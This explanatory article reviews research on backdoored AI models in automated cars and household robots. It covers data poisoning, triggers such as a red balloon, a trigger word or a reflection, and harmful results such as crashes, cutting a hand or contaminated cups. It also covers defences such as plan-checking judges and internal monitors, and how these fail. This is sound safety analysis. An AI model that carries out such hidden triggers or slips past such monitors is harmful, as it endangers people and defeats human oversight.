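The trigger in *Stop-and-Go* is a particular combination of speeds and distance at a single moment. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, used a short series of movements instead. Their simulated car tracked up to six vehicles ahead and chose between steering left, steering right, holding steady, speeding up and slowing down. If the attacker's car was in a certain position and made certain changes of lane and speed, the backdoor steered the automated car into any vehicle it could hit quickly.

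| Simulated road | Clean model: crashes without the trigger | Backdoored model: crashes without the trigger | Backdoored model: crashes with the trigger | Average time to crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, first trigger | 4% | 4% | 100% | 2.6 s |
| Motorway, second trigger | 4% | 2% | 100% | 2.3 s |
| Two-way road with overtaking | 4% | 4% | 100% | 4.4 s |
| Roundabout | 20% | 24% | 98.5% | 1.8 s |

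Yu and Liu give traffic jams and insurance claims as the attacker's aims, but a fraudster would be taking a large risk. The car on the simulated motorway travelled at about 107 km/h, and the attacker couldn't choose which vehicle it hit, so the crash could easily kill several people and lead to a thorough investigation. A terrorist would worry less about this, and so might a competitor who was willing to kill.

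Even the clean car crashed in 4% of motorway runs, which lasted about 40 seconds each, and in a fifth of roundabout runs, which is too often for any company to put it on the road. Yu and Liu report that, without the trigger, the backdoor changed the car's performance by at most 3.1%, so the compromised car drove about as badly as the clean one. The experiment doesn't show whether the same backdoor would stay hidden in a car that almost never crashes.

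The attack worked much better on cars with a memory of earlier moments. A version without memory crashed in 0% to 31% of triggered runs, presumably because it could not recognise a series of movements. A version with memory, but no mechanism for judging which nearby cars mattered most, crashed in 33% to 79%. The design in the table has both and drove best overall. Leaving out memory would make the car harder to attack but could also make it drive worse. Without a backdoor, the version with no memory crashed in 38% of roundabout runs, compared with 20% for the design in the table.

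The study gives no false activation rate. In the recorded runs, some other cars made similar movements but didn't cause a crash, because they were in the wrong position to activate the trigger. A robotaxi fleet would meet far more traffic than in these runs, and an innocent driver might eventually activate the trigger by accident.

### Cruise control and lane keeping

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl* (2026), attacked a simpler part of the car. Once the driving software has decided on a speed and a path, a controller works out how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to turn the wheels. A common type, called PID, calculates each command as

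$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i T_s + K_d\,\frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}.$$

Here $e_k$ is the error at step $k$, for example the difference between the actual and the desired distance to the car in front, and $T_s$ is the time between measurements. The command depends on the current error, the errors so far and how fast the error is changing, weighted by the constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ respectively. LQR, another common type of controller, multiplies several measurements by its own constants.

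Engineers can tune the controller's three constants using recorded drives, so someone who alters the recordings can alter the constants. The attack makes the controller overreact to disturbances with a particular rhythm, much as a child on a swing goes higher when the pushes are well timed. The car handles other disturbances normally. The constants don't contain a hidden instruction, because three numbers are too few to hold one.

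The cruise-control scenario involves three cars, with the attacker at the front, an innocent driver in the middle and the victim at the back. The attacker repeatedly speeds up and slows down. The middle car does the same to keep its distance, and the victim's controller gets further out of step until the victim hits the middle car. Anyone in those two cars may be injured, while the attacker drives on. Someone with a grudge against the manufacturer could gain from this, as could a fraudster if an accomplice drove the middle car and made a claim.

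Burbano and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, at speeds from 72 to 104 km/h. When the attacker's acceleration stayed at or below 3 m/s², the victim crashed in 33% of runs with a PID controller and 78% with an LQR controller. With accelerations of 3.5 to 5 m/s², it crashed every time. Cars without the backdoor never crashed. In one run that began at 72 km/h, the victim sped up to 100 km/h while the other cars were slowing down. It hit the middle car about 12 seconds after the attack began, with a speed difference of 19 km/h.

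The cars followed one another at 15 or 20 metres, which is between half a second and one second of travel at these speeds. Drivers commonly learn to leave two seconds. Controllers without the backdoor handled the same gaps, so the backdoor caused the crashes, but a longer gap would give the car more time to recover.

In the lane-keeping scenario, the attacker places patches on the road that disturb the camera's estimate of the lane's position. The victim's car swings from side to side until it crosses the line, by about 1.3 metres (62% of the car's width) with a PID controller and 0.9 metres (43%) with an LQR controller. On a two-way road this could cause a head-on collision, probably the worst outcome in any of these experiments. An attacker who wants to hurt a particular driver could put the patches on that driver's route, and cars without the backdoor would pass over them safely. However,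 the police could find the patches afterwards.

The comparison with a clean car is limited because the researchers chose a disturbance just strong enough to make that car touch the line, then applied it to the backdoored one. A slightly stronger disturbance would have pushed the clean car over the line too, though not as far.

The only physical test used small robot vehicles, one following the other at 1 m/s in a laboratory. The gentlest manoeuvre caused a collision in half the runs, and the two stronger ones caused a collision in every run. Robots without the backdoor never collided. The effect therefore occurs with real sensors and motors, but it is much less clear what would happen with a two-tonne car that has other safety systems.

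A manufacturer might not find the problem by searching for dangerous situations in a simulator. Burbano and colleagues tried this with Acero, a program that looks for manoeuvres that make automated cars crash. In more than 15 hours on each controller, it found one crash with PID and none with LQR.

### A defence that comes with a guarantee

Burbano and colleagues also tried to make the controllers safe during tuning. Their simpler defence penalises large values, and it reduced the PID cruise controller's strongest amplification from about 1.5 times to 1.1 times. But the LQR cruise controller still amplified the worst rhythm about fivefold, no matter how heavily they applied the penalty.

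For LQR they therefore developed a second defence, which assumes that someone may have tampered with the recordings. In simplified form, it looks for the constants $K$ that solve

$$\min_K\ L(K)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert G_K\rVert_\infty \le \gamma\ \text{ for every change of size at most } \varepsilon .$$

$L(K)$ measures how poorly the controller performs on the recordings. $\lVert G_K\rVert_\infty$ is the strongest amplification at any rhythm, and $\gamma$ is the limit the developer will accept. There are infinitely many possible changes to the recordings, but the researchers show that one condition, which a computer can check, covers them all. They report that in several simulations with this defence, an attacker could not cause a crash.

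The guarantee fails if the attacker changed the data by more than $\varepsilon$, and the developer has to guess how large $\varepsilon$ should be. The guarantee also covers only the controller. If the software above it commands the car to accelerate towards a pedestrian, even a perfectly tuned controller will carry out the command. None of the other four studies offers a comparable guarantee, which would be much harder to give for a large neural network than for a handful of constants.

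### A balloon that makes the model say "accelerate"

Some experimental driving systems use a model that processes both images and language to decide what the car should do. The model answers in words, and conventional software turns the answer into movement. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents BadVLMDriver, an attack that assumes a carmaker gets this model from a malicious supplier.

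In the best-known version, the camera records a pedestrian holding a red balloon, and the model answers that the safe action is to accelerate suddenly. If the car did so, it would hit the pedestrian. Ni and colleagues tested this on 100 photographs of people with balloons, including some they took themselves, and the model gave the dangerous answer for 92%. The experiment didn't test whether a car would act on that answer.

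It's hard to say who would gain from using a balloon as the trigger. Balloons appear on many streets, so the victim could be any child near a compromised car. This might suit a terrorist or a competitor who doesn't care who gets hurt. Someone targeting a particular person would have to get that person to carry a balloon in front of a compromised car.

In further tests, the researchers digitally inserted one of five objects into road images. The attack was meant to trigger either sudden acceleration or sudden braking, which could cause a rear-end collision. It worked on 57% to 90% of these images, depending on the object, the model and the action. One of the objects was a traffic cone, and a company would probably discover that backdoor when a test car first encountered roadworks.

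The paper's introduction pairs the 92% with a false activation rate of 0.3%, but the correct rate is 1.1%, which was measured on ordinary road images and appears in the main results for the balloon and sudden acceleration. The 0.3% comes from a separate comparison in which the attack worked on 83.3% of images.

Either rate would be high on the road. If the car queries the model once a second, it would get a false instruction to accelerate about every 90 seconds at 1.1%, and about every five and a half minutes at 0.3%. Consecutive camera frames are similar, so the errors would probably come in bursts, but a test driver should still notice them on the first day. The conventional software might ignore a single strange answer, but then it might also ignore the one that the balloon triggers.

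A test of general ability would have missed the backdoor, because the compromised model scored 79.6% on a standard set of questions about images, close to the clean model's 79.8%. When the trigger was a football, further training on 3,000 clean road images made the attack much less successful. However, INFUSE has since shown that backdoors in robot models can survive such training.

### A reflection that delays the answer

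*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to delay the model's answer without making it wrong. When a faint reflection appears in the front camera's image, the model produces an irrelevant story or a fake update notice before correctly answering the question about the road. A car that waited for the answer would brake late and might injure someone in front of it. This would be most useful to an attacker who wants the crash to look like an accident, because the model's decision would still be correct.

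The researchers digitally added the reflections to recorded driving images and tested two models. When they poisoned 10% of the training images, the attack worked on 0% to 46% of images, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added text. It worked on up to 71% when they poisoned 20%, and on less than 3% when they poisoned 5%. An attacker who needs to poison this much data is probably a contractor or someone who publishes a finished model.

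Liu, Wang and colleagues inferred the delay from the length of the answers rather than timing it. In their example, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. At an assumed speed of 50 words a second, the 52 extra words would take about one second. Only 28% of the answers contained the story, so those answers probably grew by much more than the average.

But at the same speed, the ordinary 177-word answer would take three and a half seconds, so a car that waited for all of it before braking would be dangerous even without a backdoor. A practical system would need much shorter answers, and it could then also reject any that ran too long. The study shows that a trigger can lengthen an answer, but whether this would delay a real car's reactions depends on how the rest of the software uses that answer.

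### What one second costs

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2\times 8} \approx 12\ \text{metres}$$

to stop, so it stops with 8 metres to spare. If it brakes one second late, it first covers 13.9 metres at full speed and has only 6.1 metres left. Its speed when it reaches the obstacle is

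$$\sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - vt)} = \sqrt{13.9^2 - 2\times 8\times 6.1} \approx 9.8\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 35 km/h, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $t$ is the delay.

| Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops 8 m short |
| 0.5 s | Stops 1 m short |
| 0.75 s | Hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h |
| 1 s | Hits it at about 35 km/h |
| 1.25 s | Hits it at about 44 km/h |

In this example, the car still stops safely if it brakes half a second late, but braking a full second late causes a collision that could kill a pedestrian. If the obstacle were 30 metres ahead, the car would stop in time even with a full second's delay. An attacker who controls only the delay therefore can't be sure of the result.

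Such a delay could easily look like slow perception. A driving system often needs several camera frames to classify a shape as a person, a shadow or a plastic bag, and darkness or glare slows this down. The car's record would show that it correctly recognised the obstacle, chose to brake and braked hard, but did so late.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also built in a one-second pause before emergency braking so that the car would not react to false alarms. Nobody had tampered with the car, but if a backdoor had caused a similar delay, investigators could plausibly have blamed the changing classifications or the built-in pause instead.

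### What could interrupt the chain

The table rates four safeguards that could act before a crash. The ratings are judgements based on how each scenario unfolds, because the studies don't report tests against a full set of vehicle safety systems.

| Scenario | Attentive driver | Separate emergency braking | Second sensor | Lower speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance crash | Unlikely, with about a second to react | Probably | No | No, the car is already slow |
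| Traffic jam | Probably, by taking over | No | No | No |
| Crash after another car's movements | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the obstacle is in front | No | Makes it less severe |
| Cruise control | Probably | Probably, or at least a softer impact | No | Makes it less severe |
| Lane keeping | Probably | No | Probably | Makes it less severe |
| Balloon | Perhaps | Probably | No | Makes it less severe |
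| Braking one second late | No | Partly | Only if it can trigger the brakes | Yes, at 30 km/h |

An attentive driver helps most when the fault builds up slowly. The simulated cruise-control crash took about 12 seconds, long enough for a driver to notice the car behaving oddly and brake. In the 50 km/h example, the car reaches the obstacle after 1.4 seconds if nobody brakes, and a driver may need 1.5 seconds just to react. Drivers also stop paying attention when a car usually drives well. The person supervising the Uber car had been looking at a phone. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, and its remote staff can't step in that quickly.

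A separate emergency braking system is probably the best protection against the balloon and the insurance crash. It uses its own program to detect an imminent collision and brakes regardless of the driving model's output. To avoid false alarms, it waits until a crash is nearly certain. In the example above, braking after 0.75 seconds instead of one second would lower the impact speed from 35 to 23 km/h but would not prevent the collision. Emergency braking also can't correct a swerve or stop a car from braking for no reason. It offers no protection if the manufacturer switches it off, as Uber had done with the Volvo's own system while the computer was driving, or if it relies on the compromised model to recognise obstacles.

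A second sensor, such as radar or a laser scanner, can correct a mistake about what is around the car. Against the road patches, a laser scanner or a detailed map might show where the lane really is. In most of the other scenarios, though, the car has already sensed the situation correctly. The balloon model had the pedestrian in view when it output an instruction to accelerate, and *Stop-and-Go*'s controller had the correct distance to the other car. More accurate measurements won't help if the same compromised model still controls how the car responds to them.

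A lower speed limit works because it leaves more room for error. At 30 km/h, the car in the example could brake one second late and still stop about 7 metres short of the obstacle. The limit has to be in software that the driving model can't override, or a backdoor could make the car accelerate past it. On a motorway, though, a car doing 30 km/h is itself a hazard. The limit also wouldn't have prevented the insurance crash, which happened at 14 km/h.

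After a first crash, logs may prevent another by exposing the backdoor, but they have to include the model's inputs and outputs as well as the car's speed and braking. A funny story in the log would make the reflection attack obvious if someone looked, though Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that people could see the long answer and think the model just "rambles". To detect a silent delay, investigators would have to run the recorded sensor data through a clean model of the same design and compare the timing.

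Even a complete log may not show who was responsible. In the insurance crash, the log would identify the car in front, and a check of earlier claims might then show who was responsible. In the cruise-control attack, the middle car may hide the attacker's car from the victim's cameras, and the attacker does not stop after the crash. A single crash near a red balloon would look like a coincidence. The manufacturer would have a good chance of finding the connection only after several crashes, and only if somebody compared the recordings.

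## How a hidden trigger could make a household robot dangerous

A car has only a few ways to hurt someone, because it can only speed up, slow down and turn. A kitchen robot can pour, cut, heat, carry and throw things away, and it can do each of these to hundreds of objects. These actions are usually harmless, but an attacker can make them dangerous by changing the object, the place or the order while leaving the rest of the plan alone. For example, the robot could cut a hand, put a knife down on a sofa, or pour coffee into a cup that held bleach a minute earlier.

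This variety also makes a kitchen harder to protect than a road. Emergency braking only has to detect an imminent collision, but a safety system in a kitchen has no single event to watch for.

### Cutting an apple, or a hand

In the fullest experiment on a household task planner, *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University attacked a planner that combines a large language model with a small set of extra parameters. The model runs on a central server and can be shared by many robots, while the extra parameters adapt it to one robot's job. The attacker either supplies the training data for this adaptation or carries it out, but can't alter the shared model or the robot. A data supplier or contractor could therefore plant the backdoor, and anyone who can talk to the robot and knows the trigger word could activate it by including the word in a request.

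The researchers demonstrated the attack with a request to serve an apple. In the ordinary plan, as described in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026), the robot finds the apple, puts it on a cutting board, finds a knife, grabs it and cuts the apple. When the request contained a trigger word, the robot followed the same steps until the last, which was to cut a hand, so someone watching would have had no reason to worry until the robot was already holding the knife.

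Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models, each with two trigger words. The attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. Each of the three steps in the harmful plan (find the knife, grab it, cut the hand) counted for a third of the score, so a plan that stopped after the robot had grabbed the knife would still have scored 67%. But even if every missing point in the lowest score came from the last step, the plan would still have included cutting the hand in about 92% of trials.

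Different words could also trigger different plans in the same model. One word made the planner cut a hand, and another made it put a cat on the stove and turn the stove on. Both attacks scored 99.1%.

The paper's "clean data accuracy" measures how often plans for requests without a trigger contained no harmful steps, so it is closer to the opposite of a false activation rate than to clean performance in the sense used so far. It ranged from 99.4% to 100%. If the worst model's 0.6% shortfall carried over to a home, a robot that did 20 tasks a day would plan something harmful about every eight days. An owner would probably notice that before the attacker had used the backdoor.

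In a separate test, the researchers gave one model 10 or 20 triggers and then tried other words. Those words activated the harmful plan in 2.5% of cases with 10 triggers and 1.6% with 20. In a cruder version of the attack with 10 triggers, they activated it in 71.6% of cases, so a careless attacker might reveal the backdoor almost immediately.

The researchers tested whether the planner could still do its job by running its plans in VirtualHome, a household simulator. They used five of the models and six tasks, such as reading a book, petting a cat and turning on a light.

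| Model | Tasks completed, no backdoor | Tasks completed, backdoor but no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Success rates on individual tasks changed much more than the averages. With the backdoor, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B petted the cat in 36.9% of attempts, down from 73.8%, while Llama-2-7B's success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Two training runs probably differ this much by chance, so the small rise in every average doesn't show that the backdoor improved the planner. But because no average fell, a buyer could not have identified the compromised version by counting completed tasks. All the models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and none was a commercial model of the kind a robot company might rent.

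The physical test used a robot arm on a wheeled base, with a camera overhead. The researchers put toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table, and the robot carried out the harmful plan. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, the project's web page, shows this run next to an ordinary one, along with a simulated harmful plan that began as a request to cook an egg. The researchers give no success rate for the physical robot. The toy hand also lay still in the camera's view, while a person would probably pull their hand away. The demonstration depended on the robot having a cutting skill that accepted a hand as its object, which a manufacturer could easily rule out.

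The most likely attacker here is someone who wants to hurt one person and can speak to the robot while that person is standing at the counter. But the attack wouldn't look much like an accident, because the robot's record would contain an odd word in the request and a plan to cut a hand. An investigator would know from either that something was wrong with the model.

### Harm made from ordinary steps

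A cleverer attacker would want a plan with no such line in it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) introduces HarmPlan, a collection of such plans for testing defences. It uses 750 ordinary plans from VirtualHome, for jobs such as preparing food, cleaning and tidying, and 91 harmful behaviours written to be inserted into them. Fifty of the behaviours are direct and take 4 to 6 actions. The other 41 take 6 to 13 actions, and the harm is apparent only when the actions are considered together.

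The behaviours fall into six categories. The last column is a judgement about who might gain, since HarmPlan doesn't cover motives.

| Category | Example | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Put paper on the stove and switch it on | Someone who wants to hurt the household, or a fraudster |
| Electrical hazard | Put a metal fork in the microwave and switch it on | An insider or competitor |
| Property damage | Break a mirror on the floor | An insider or fraudster |
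| Harm to animals | Put the cat on the stove and switch it on | A stalker who wants to frighten the owner |
| Loss of important items | Throw a phone in the bin | Someone who wants to isolate the owner |
| Poisoning or contamination | Pour detergent into a drinking glass | Someone who wants to hurt one person |

None of HarmPlan's categories covers direct injury to a person, so the severed finger from the same group's other paper doesn't fit in the table. Scalds, falls and a front door left unlocked don't fit either. A threat model that copied HarmPlan's list would need to add these harms.

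The contaminated coffee is an example of the slower behaviours. The robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee. Each step looks normal on its own, because people do put cleaning products into containers, robots are supposed to carry cups to tables, and the owner asked for coffee. Serving the coffee is dangerous because of the bleach poured earlier, which can't be detected from that step alone. If the robot had served the coffee first and cleaned with the cup afterwards, the same actions would have hurt nobody.

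Putting harmless steps between the harmful ones helps to hide how they are connected. In HarmPlan's easy cases, the harmful actions are next to each other at the beginning or end of the plan. In the medium cases, two to four harmless steps separate them, and in the hard cases, at least five do. Someone reading a long plan would have to remember a particular cup while reading through steps for walking, opening cupboards and wiping surfaces.

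Altaweel and colleagues carried out one of the medium plans with a real robot. The robot was asked to serve coffee, and while doing so it threw away a box containing medicine. This would look like tidying up to anyone who didn't remember what was in the box, and the family would probably assume that a person had thrown it out by mistake.

HarmPlan shows that such plans exist and can run in a simulator, but the researchers inserted the harmful steps into existing plans, sometimes with a language model's help, so it doesn't show that a backdoor can reliably produce the subtle ones. The two harmful plans that *MuTRAP*'s planners learned had only three and five steps, and a person reading either would object to the last step.

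### When the robot sees the trigger

Someone has to say a spoken trigger aloud, but if the trigger is an object, the attacker can leave it in the house or choose something already there. The agents in *BEAT* planned from camera images in two household simulators. In one, the sight of a kitchen knife made the agent abandon its task, pick up the knife and put it on the sofa. In the other, the agent picked up a vase and dropped it on the floor. A successful attack required the agent to stay on the attacker's task for nine steps on average.

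| Model and simulator | Attacker's task completed, trigger present | Ordinary task completed, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, knife | 77.9% | 18% |
| InternVL3, knife | 74.1% | 23% |
| Qwen2-VL, vase | 59.2% | 34% |
| InternVL3, vase | 80.8% | 26% |

These agents were far better at the attacker's job than at their owner's, because the attacker's job was always the same and the owner's tasks varied. A robot that is clumsy at household tasks may therefore still be effective for an attacker. Models trained in the same way without a backdoor did no better at ordinary tasks (17% to 32%), so poor performance would not have exposed the attack. Nor would it have done so in the test where BALD's planner was meant to put a knife on the bed, since even the normally tuned planner completed only about 40% of its tasks.

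*BEAT* also tests GPT-4o, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The service didn't allow the second stage of their training, and the attack success rate was lower, at 32.4% with the knife and 55.8% with the vase. Training without this stage also led to many more false activations, up to 81.3% of trigger-free runs for one of the open models. With both stages, the two open models had none. But each simulator had only about 100 trigger-free tests, and if the true rate were 1%, 100 tests would show no false activations more than a third of the time.

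A knife is a strange choice of trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because nearly every kitchen has one. The backdoor would activate on the robot's first day in most homes, and probably earlier, in the manufacturer's test kitchen. When the researchers left the knife in odd places, such as a bathroom or a garden, the backdoor still activated in 92.3% of cases. Such a common trigger might suit a competitor who wants many robots to misbehave, but an attacker with one victim in mind would need a rarer one.

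Evidence from physical robots is scarcer. *TrojanRobot*, a 2024 attack by Wang, Pan and colleagues, placed the backdoor in the vision model that locates objects for a robot arm. When the trigger object was in view, a real arm could confuse the objects in its instruction, fail to move, or reach for an object the attacker had chosen. The attack did not change the language model that wrote the plan, so checking the plan alone would not have revealed the problem.

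In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked π0, a VLA, so there was no written plan to check. Their triggers were ordinary features of a room, such as a bag in the background, or the state of an object, such as whether a cup had its lid on. In one test, a real robot arm had to put an ink bottle on a sheet of paper. When the bag was there, the arm drifted off course, hovered some way from the bottle and missed it. In another test, the arm stopped short of the rim of a bowl and closed its gripper on empty air.

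These are small mistakes, and owners of household robots will see many like them. An and colleagues count any failed task as a successful attack, as *BadVLA* did, and they report no percentages for the real arm. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 57.8% to 100% of trials with these two kinds of trigger. An injury would require a different task, such as putting down a pan of hot oil. If the arm missed the table by five centimetres, the oil could burn someone badly, and people would take it for an accident.

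A trigger like the cup lid is convenient for a relative or carer, who can put the lid on or take it off without attracting attention. But anyone else in the house can do the same, so the robot might fail whenever someone leaves the lid on, and the owner might eventually notice the pattern.

### What the robot's body allows

A backdoor can't make a robot stronger or faster than its motors allow. The UR5e arm used in the Binghamton experiments can reach about 85 cm and lift about 5 kg, which is enough for a full kettle or a heavy pan but not an adult. Anyone more than a metre away from a fixed arm is safe unless it throws or spills something. Robots on wheels or legs can follow a person into the next room, though stairs or a closed door will stop many of them.

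The faster the robot moves, the less time a victim has to get out of the way. At 0.25 m/s, a common limit for industrial robots while a person is programming them up close, an arm takes two seconds to cross half a metre. An alert adult can step back in that time, but someone who is asleep, holding a baby or facing the other way may not be able to.

Limits on a robot's strength and speed offer little protection when the object it handles causes the harm. Boiling water scalds a person however gently the robot tips the mug, and a robot that puts detergent in a drinking glass can poison someone without applying any force to them. A weak, slow robot is most dangerous when it sets up a hazard that a person encounters later.

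Unreliable robots do give some protection against long plans. If a robot gets each step right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a plan of $n$ steps with probability

$$P = 0.9^{\,n}.$$

The chance of completing every step is then 53% for six steps, 39% for nine, and 25% for the 13 steps of HarmPlan's longest behaviours. A clumsy robot is therefore most likely to fail at the longest attacks, which are also the hardest to spot in a plan. In the knife simulator, many of *BEAT*'s attacks failed because the agent took a wrong turn or fumbled the grasp after the backdoor activated. With the vase, attacks more often failed because the agent didn't recognise a small or partly hidden trigger.

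A failed attack can still cause harm. A robot that fails halfway through the coffee plan may leave a cup of bleach on the table. A better robot, with a 99% chance of completing each step, would complete the 13-step plan 88% of the time.

Of the robots now entering homes, NEO blocks cooking at first, and a person steers Tau's cleaning robots through the harder chores, so an attacker could not yet use either for everything a robot can do in a simulated kitchen. For the next year or two, the more realistic cases need only a robot that tidies up. It could put a knife in the wrong place, throw a medicine box in the bin, or leave a toy at the top of the stairs.

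### Who is most exposed

Hazards that the robot leaves behind are more dangerous to young children than to adults. A toddler can reach things left on a sofa, and may drink a glass of blue liquid found there. Children also have thinner skin than adults, so the same spill burns them more deeply. They are unlikely to realise that the robot is behaving oddly, and the conversations with Eiliko suggest that some will trust what a robot tells them.

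If an older person lives alone, nobody else is there to turn off the hob or notice missing tablets. A fall that bruises a 30-year-old can break an 80-year-old's hip. Someone with dementia may not remember whether the robot brought the pills this morning, and the family may blame a missed dose on forgetfulness, which helps an attacker who wants the harm to look like an accident.

People who depend on physical care have the fewest ways to protect themselves. They may be unable to move away, reach the emergency stop or refuse a drink the robot holds to their lips. A robot that helps someone out of bed must also be much stronger than one that folds towels, so its makers can't cap its force at a harmless level.

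The same households give an attacker more opportunities. Several carers and relatives may visit, any of whom could set off the trigger by saying a word or moving a cup, and a few may stand to gain from an inheritance. Few relatives would be able to alter the robot's model, and the same limit applies to other targeted attacks. A threat model for a care robot should still include attackers inside the house.

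### Reading the plan before the robot acts

A task planner's output is text, so another program can check it. Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both Binghamton papers, said in a statement quoted by DeGeurin that "you can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots". Even so, his group's defence, PROTEA, uses a second LLM to check the first one's output.

PROTEA first cuts the description of the home down to what the plan involves. It then checks the plan one action at a time. The judge receives the next action, the actions so far and the current state of the relevant objects, and decides whether the action is malicious. If it isn't, the language model works out how the action changes the objects, and the program stores the result for the next step. In the coffee example, the stored description of the cup should include the bleach by the time the robot reaches for the cup.

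Altaweel and colleagues compared this with a simpler check, in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full description of the home once. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge caught.

| Judge | One reading: precision | One reading: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
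| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 78.7% | Not listed | Improved |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% | 53.2% | Not listed | Improved |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% | Not listed | Improved |

For the three models with the best recall, the elaborate method was worse than the simple one because it caught about as many harmful plans but raised many more false alarms. A judge that looked at one action at a time flagged the robot for approaching a bin, turning on a light after switching off another, or throwing away clean towels. The researchers attribute the false alarms to these models' tendency to reason at length, which led them to predict harm before there was any.

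The other three models did better with PROTEA, particularly on plans with scattered steps. Much of the improvement seems to come from the first stage, since removing irrelevant objects alone raised their recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans. All six models are fairly old, and a current model might do better with either method.

Any estimate of the false alarm rate in a home depends on what share of the test plans were harmful. If half were, the figures for Grok-3-mini imply that one reading would wrongly stop 7% of ordinary plans and PROTEA 43%. For a robot that does 20 tasks a day, that is one or two false alarms a day with one reading and eight or nine with PROTEA. Almost no homes will ever face an attack, so nearly every alarm would be false, and many owners would switch the check off.

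Lost belongings were the hardest category for every judge. PROTEA did better there than the simple check, but throwing things away is a normal part of tidying, and a judge may not have the information to identify a particular envelope as important. PROTEA also relies on an accurate description of the room. If the robot's camera missed the bleach, the stored state of the cup would be wrong. An attacker who controlled both the judge and the planner would defeat PROTEA completely, so the two should come from different suppliers. PROTEA doesn't protect against *FlowHijack*, which attacks a model that has no written plan.

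### Watching the model while it moves

For a VLA, a defender has to monitor the model itself or the movement. The detector in *TMT* monitors the model's internal signals. When trained on ordinary runs of all the tasks, it caught 95.4% to 100% of triggered runs, depending on the attack, and raised false alarms in at most 1.6% of clean runs. On unfamiliar tasks, it missed up to about a quarter of triggered runs. A manufacturer can therefore expect better protection for the chores it has tested than for those customers invent.

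The timing of the alarm matters as much as the percentage. For BadVLA, the alarm came at the model's first decision with the trigger present, and for GoBA it came almost as soon. For DropVLA, which makes the robot open its gripper, it came 5.68 decisions later on average. Each decision covers a short series of movements, so the robot could already have dropped a knife or a hot mug by then.

One part of the detector also works better when an earlier attack has revealed which internal signals to watch. The part that doesn't need an earlier attack caught only 15.2% of DropVLA's triggered runs on unfamiliar tasks. The first victim may therefore have less protection than you would expect from the headline figure.

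The researchers also tested the detector against GoBA on a real robot arm, using two unfamiliar tasks with 30 runs each. Both the detector and RND, a much simpler method that looks for unusual robot states, caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms. In simulation, RND had caught only 0.57% of GoBA's triggered runs. The physical test was probably too easy to show which detector a manufacturer should choose.

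Unlike PROTEA, this detector needs access to the model's internals, so an owner can't add it to a robot whose maker keeps the model closed. It also can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. *TMT* includes a repair method that raised success on the original tasks, with the trigger present, from almost nothing to over 92%. But the repair requires training the model on scenes with and without the trigger, so the manufacturer must already know what the trigger is.

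A monitor can also check where the arm goes instead of examining the model. An and colleagues tried rejecting movements that ended more than 10 cm from the intended target. This cut their attack's success rate from 100% to 17.8% when the attack sent the arm to a fixed position, but the rate stayed at 82.2% when the attack made the arm miss slightly. A speed alarm would have had a similar weakness, because the slight miss in the recorded example happened at close to normal speed. Monitors of this kind are therefore better at catching a wild swing that might hit someone in the face than a small error in handling a pan of oil.

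### Limits outside the model

The simplest safeguards work even if every learned model in the robot is compromised, provided that they run in separate hardware or software. A force limit stops the motors when the arm meets resistance. It protects people well from the robot's own body, but much less from what the robot is holding, because injury depends on pressure, or force divided by area:

$$p = \frac{F}{A}.$$

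Suppose a robot's force is limited to 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. Spread over 50 cm² of padded hand, that force produces a pressure of 4 kilopascals, which is a gentle push. On a knife edge that is a hundredth of a millimetre wide and touches the skin along 2 cm, it produces 100 megapascals, 25,000 times as much, and the knife will cut. To prevent this, the limit would have to be far lower whenever the robot held something sharp, but then the robot couldn't cut an apple either. A force limit also wouldn't stop the robot from poisoning someone, starting a fire or taking away a phone.

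Banning the robot from using certain objects is cruder but in some ways more effective. If it can't operate the stove or the microwave and can't pick up cleaning products, four of the six examples from HarmPlan become impossible. The robot could still break a mirror or throw a phone in the bin, because it could barely tidy a room if it weren't allowed to touch mirrors and phones. A ban also fails when the robot doesn't recognise the object, for example when someone has poured detergent into an unmarked bottle. The software that recognises banned objects must also be separate from the compromised model.

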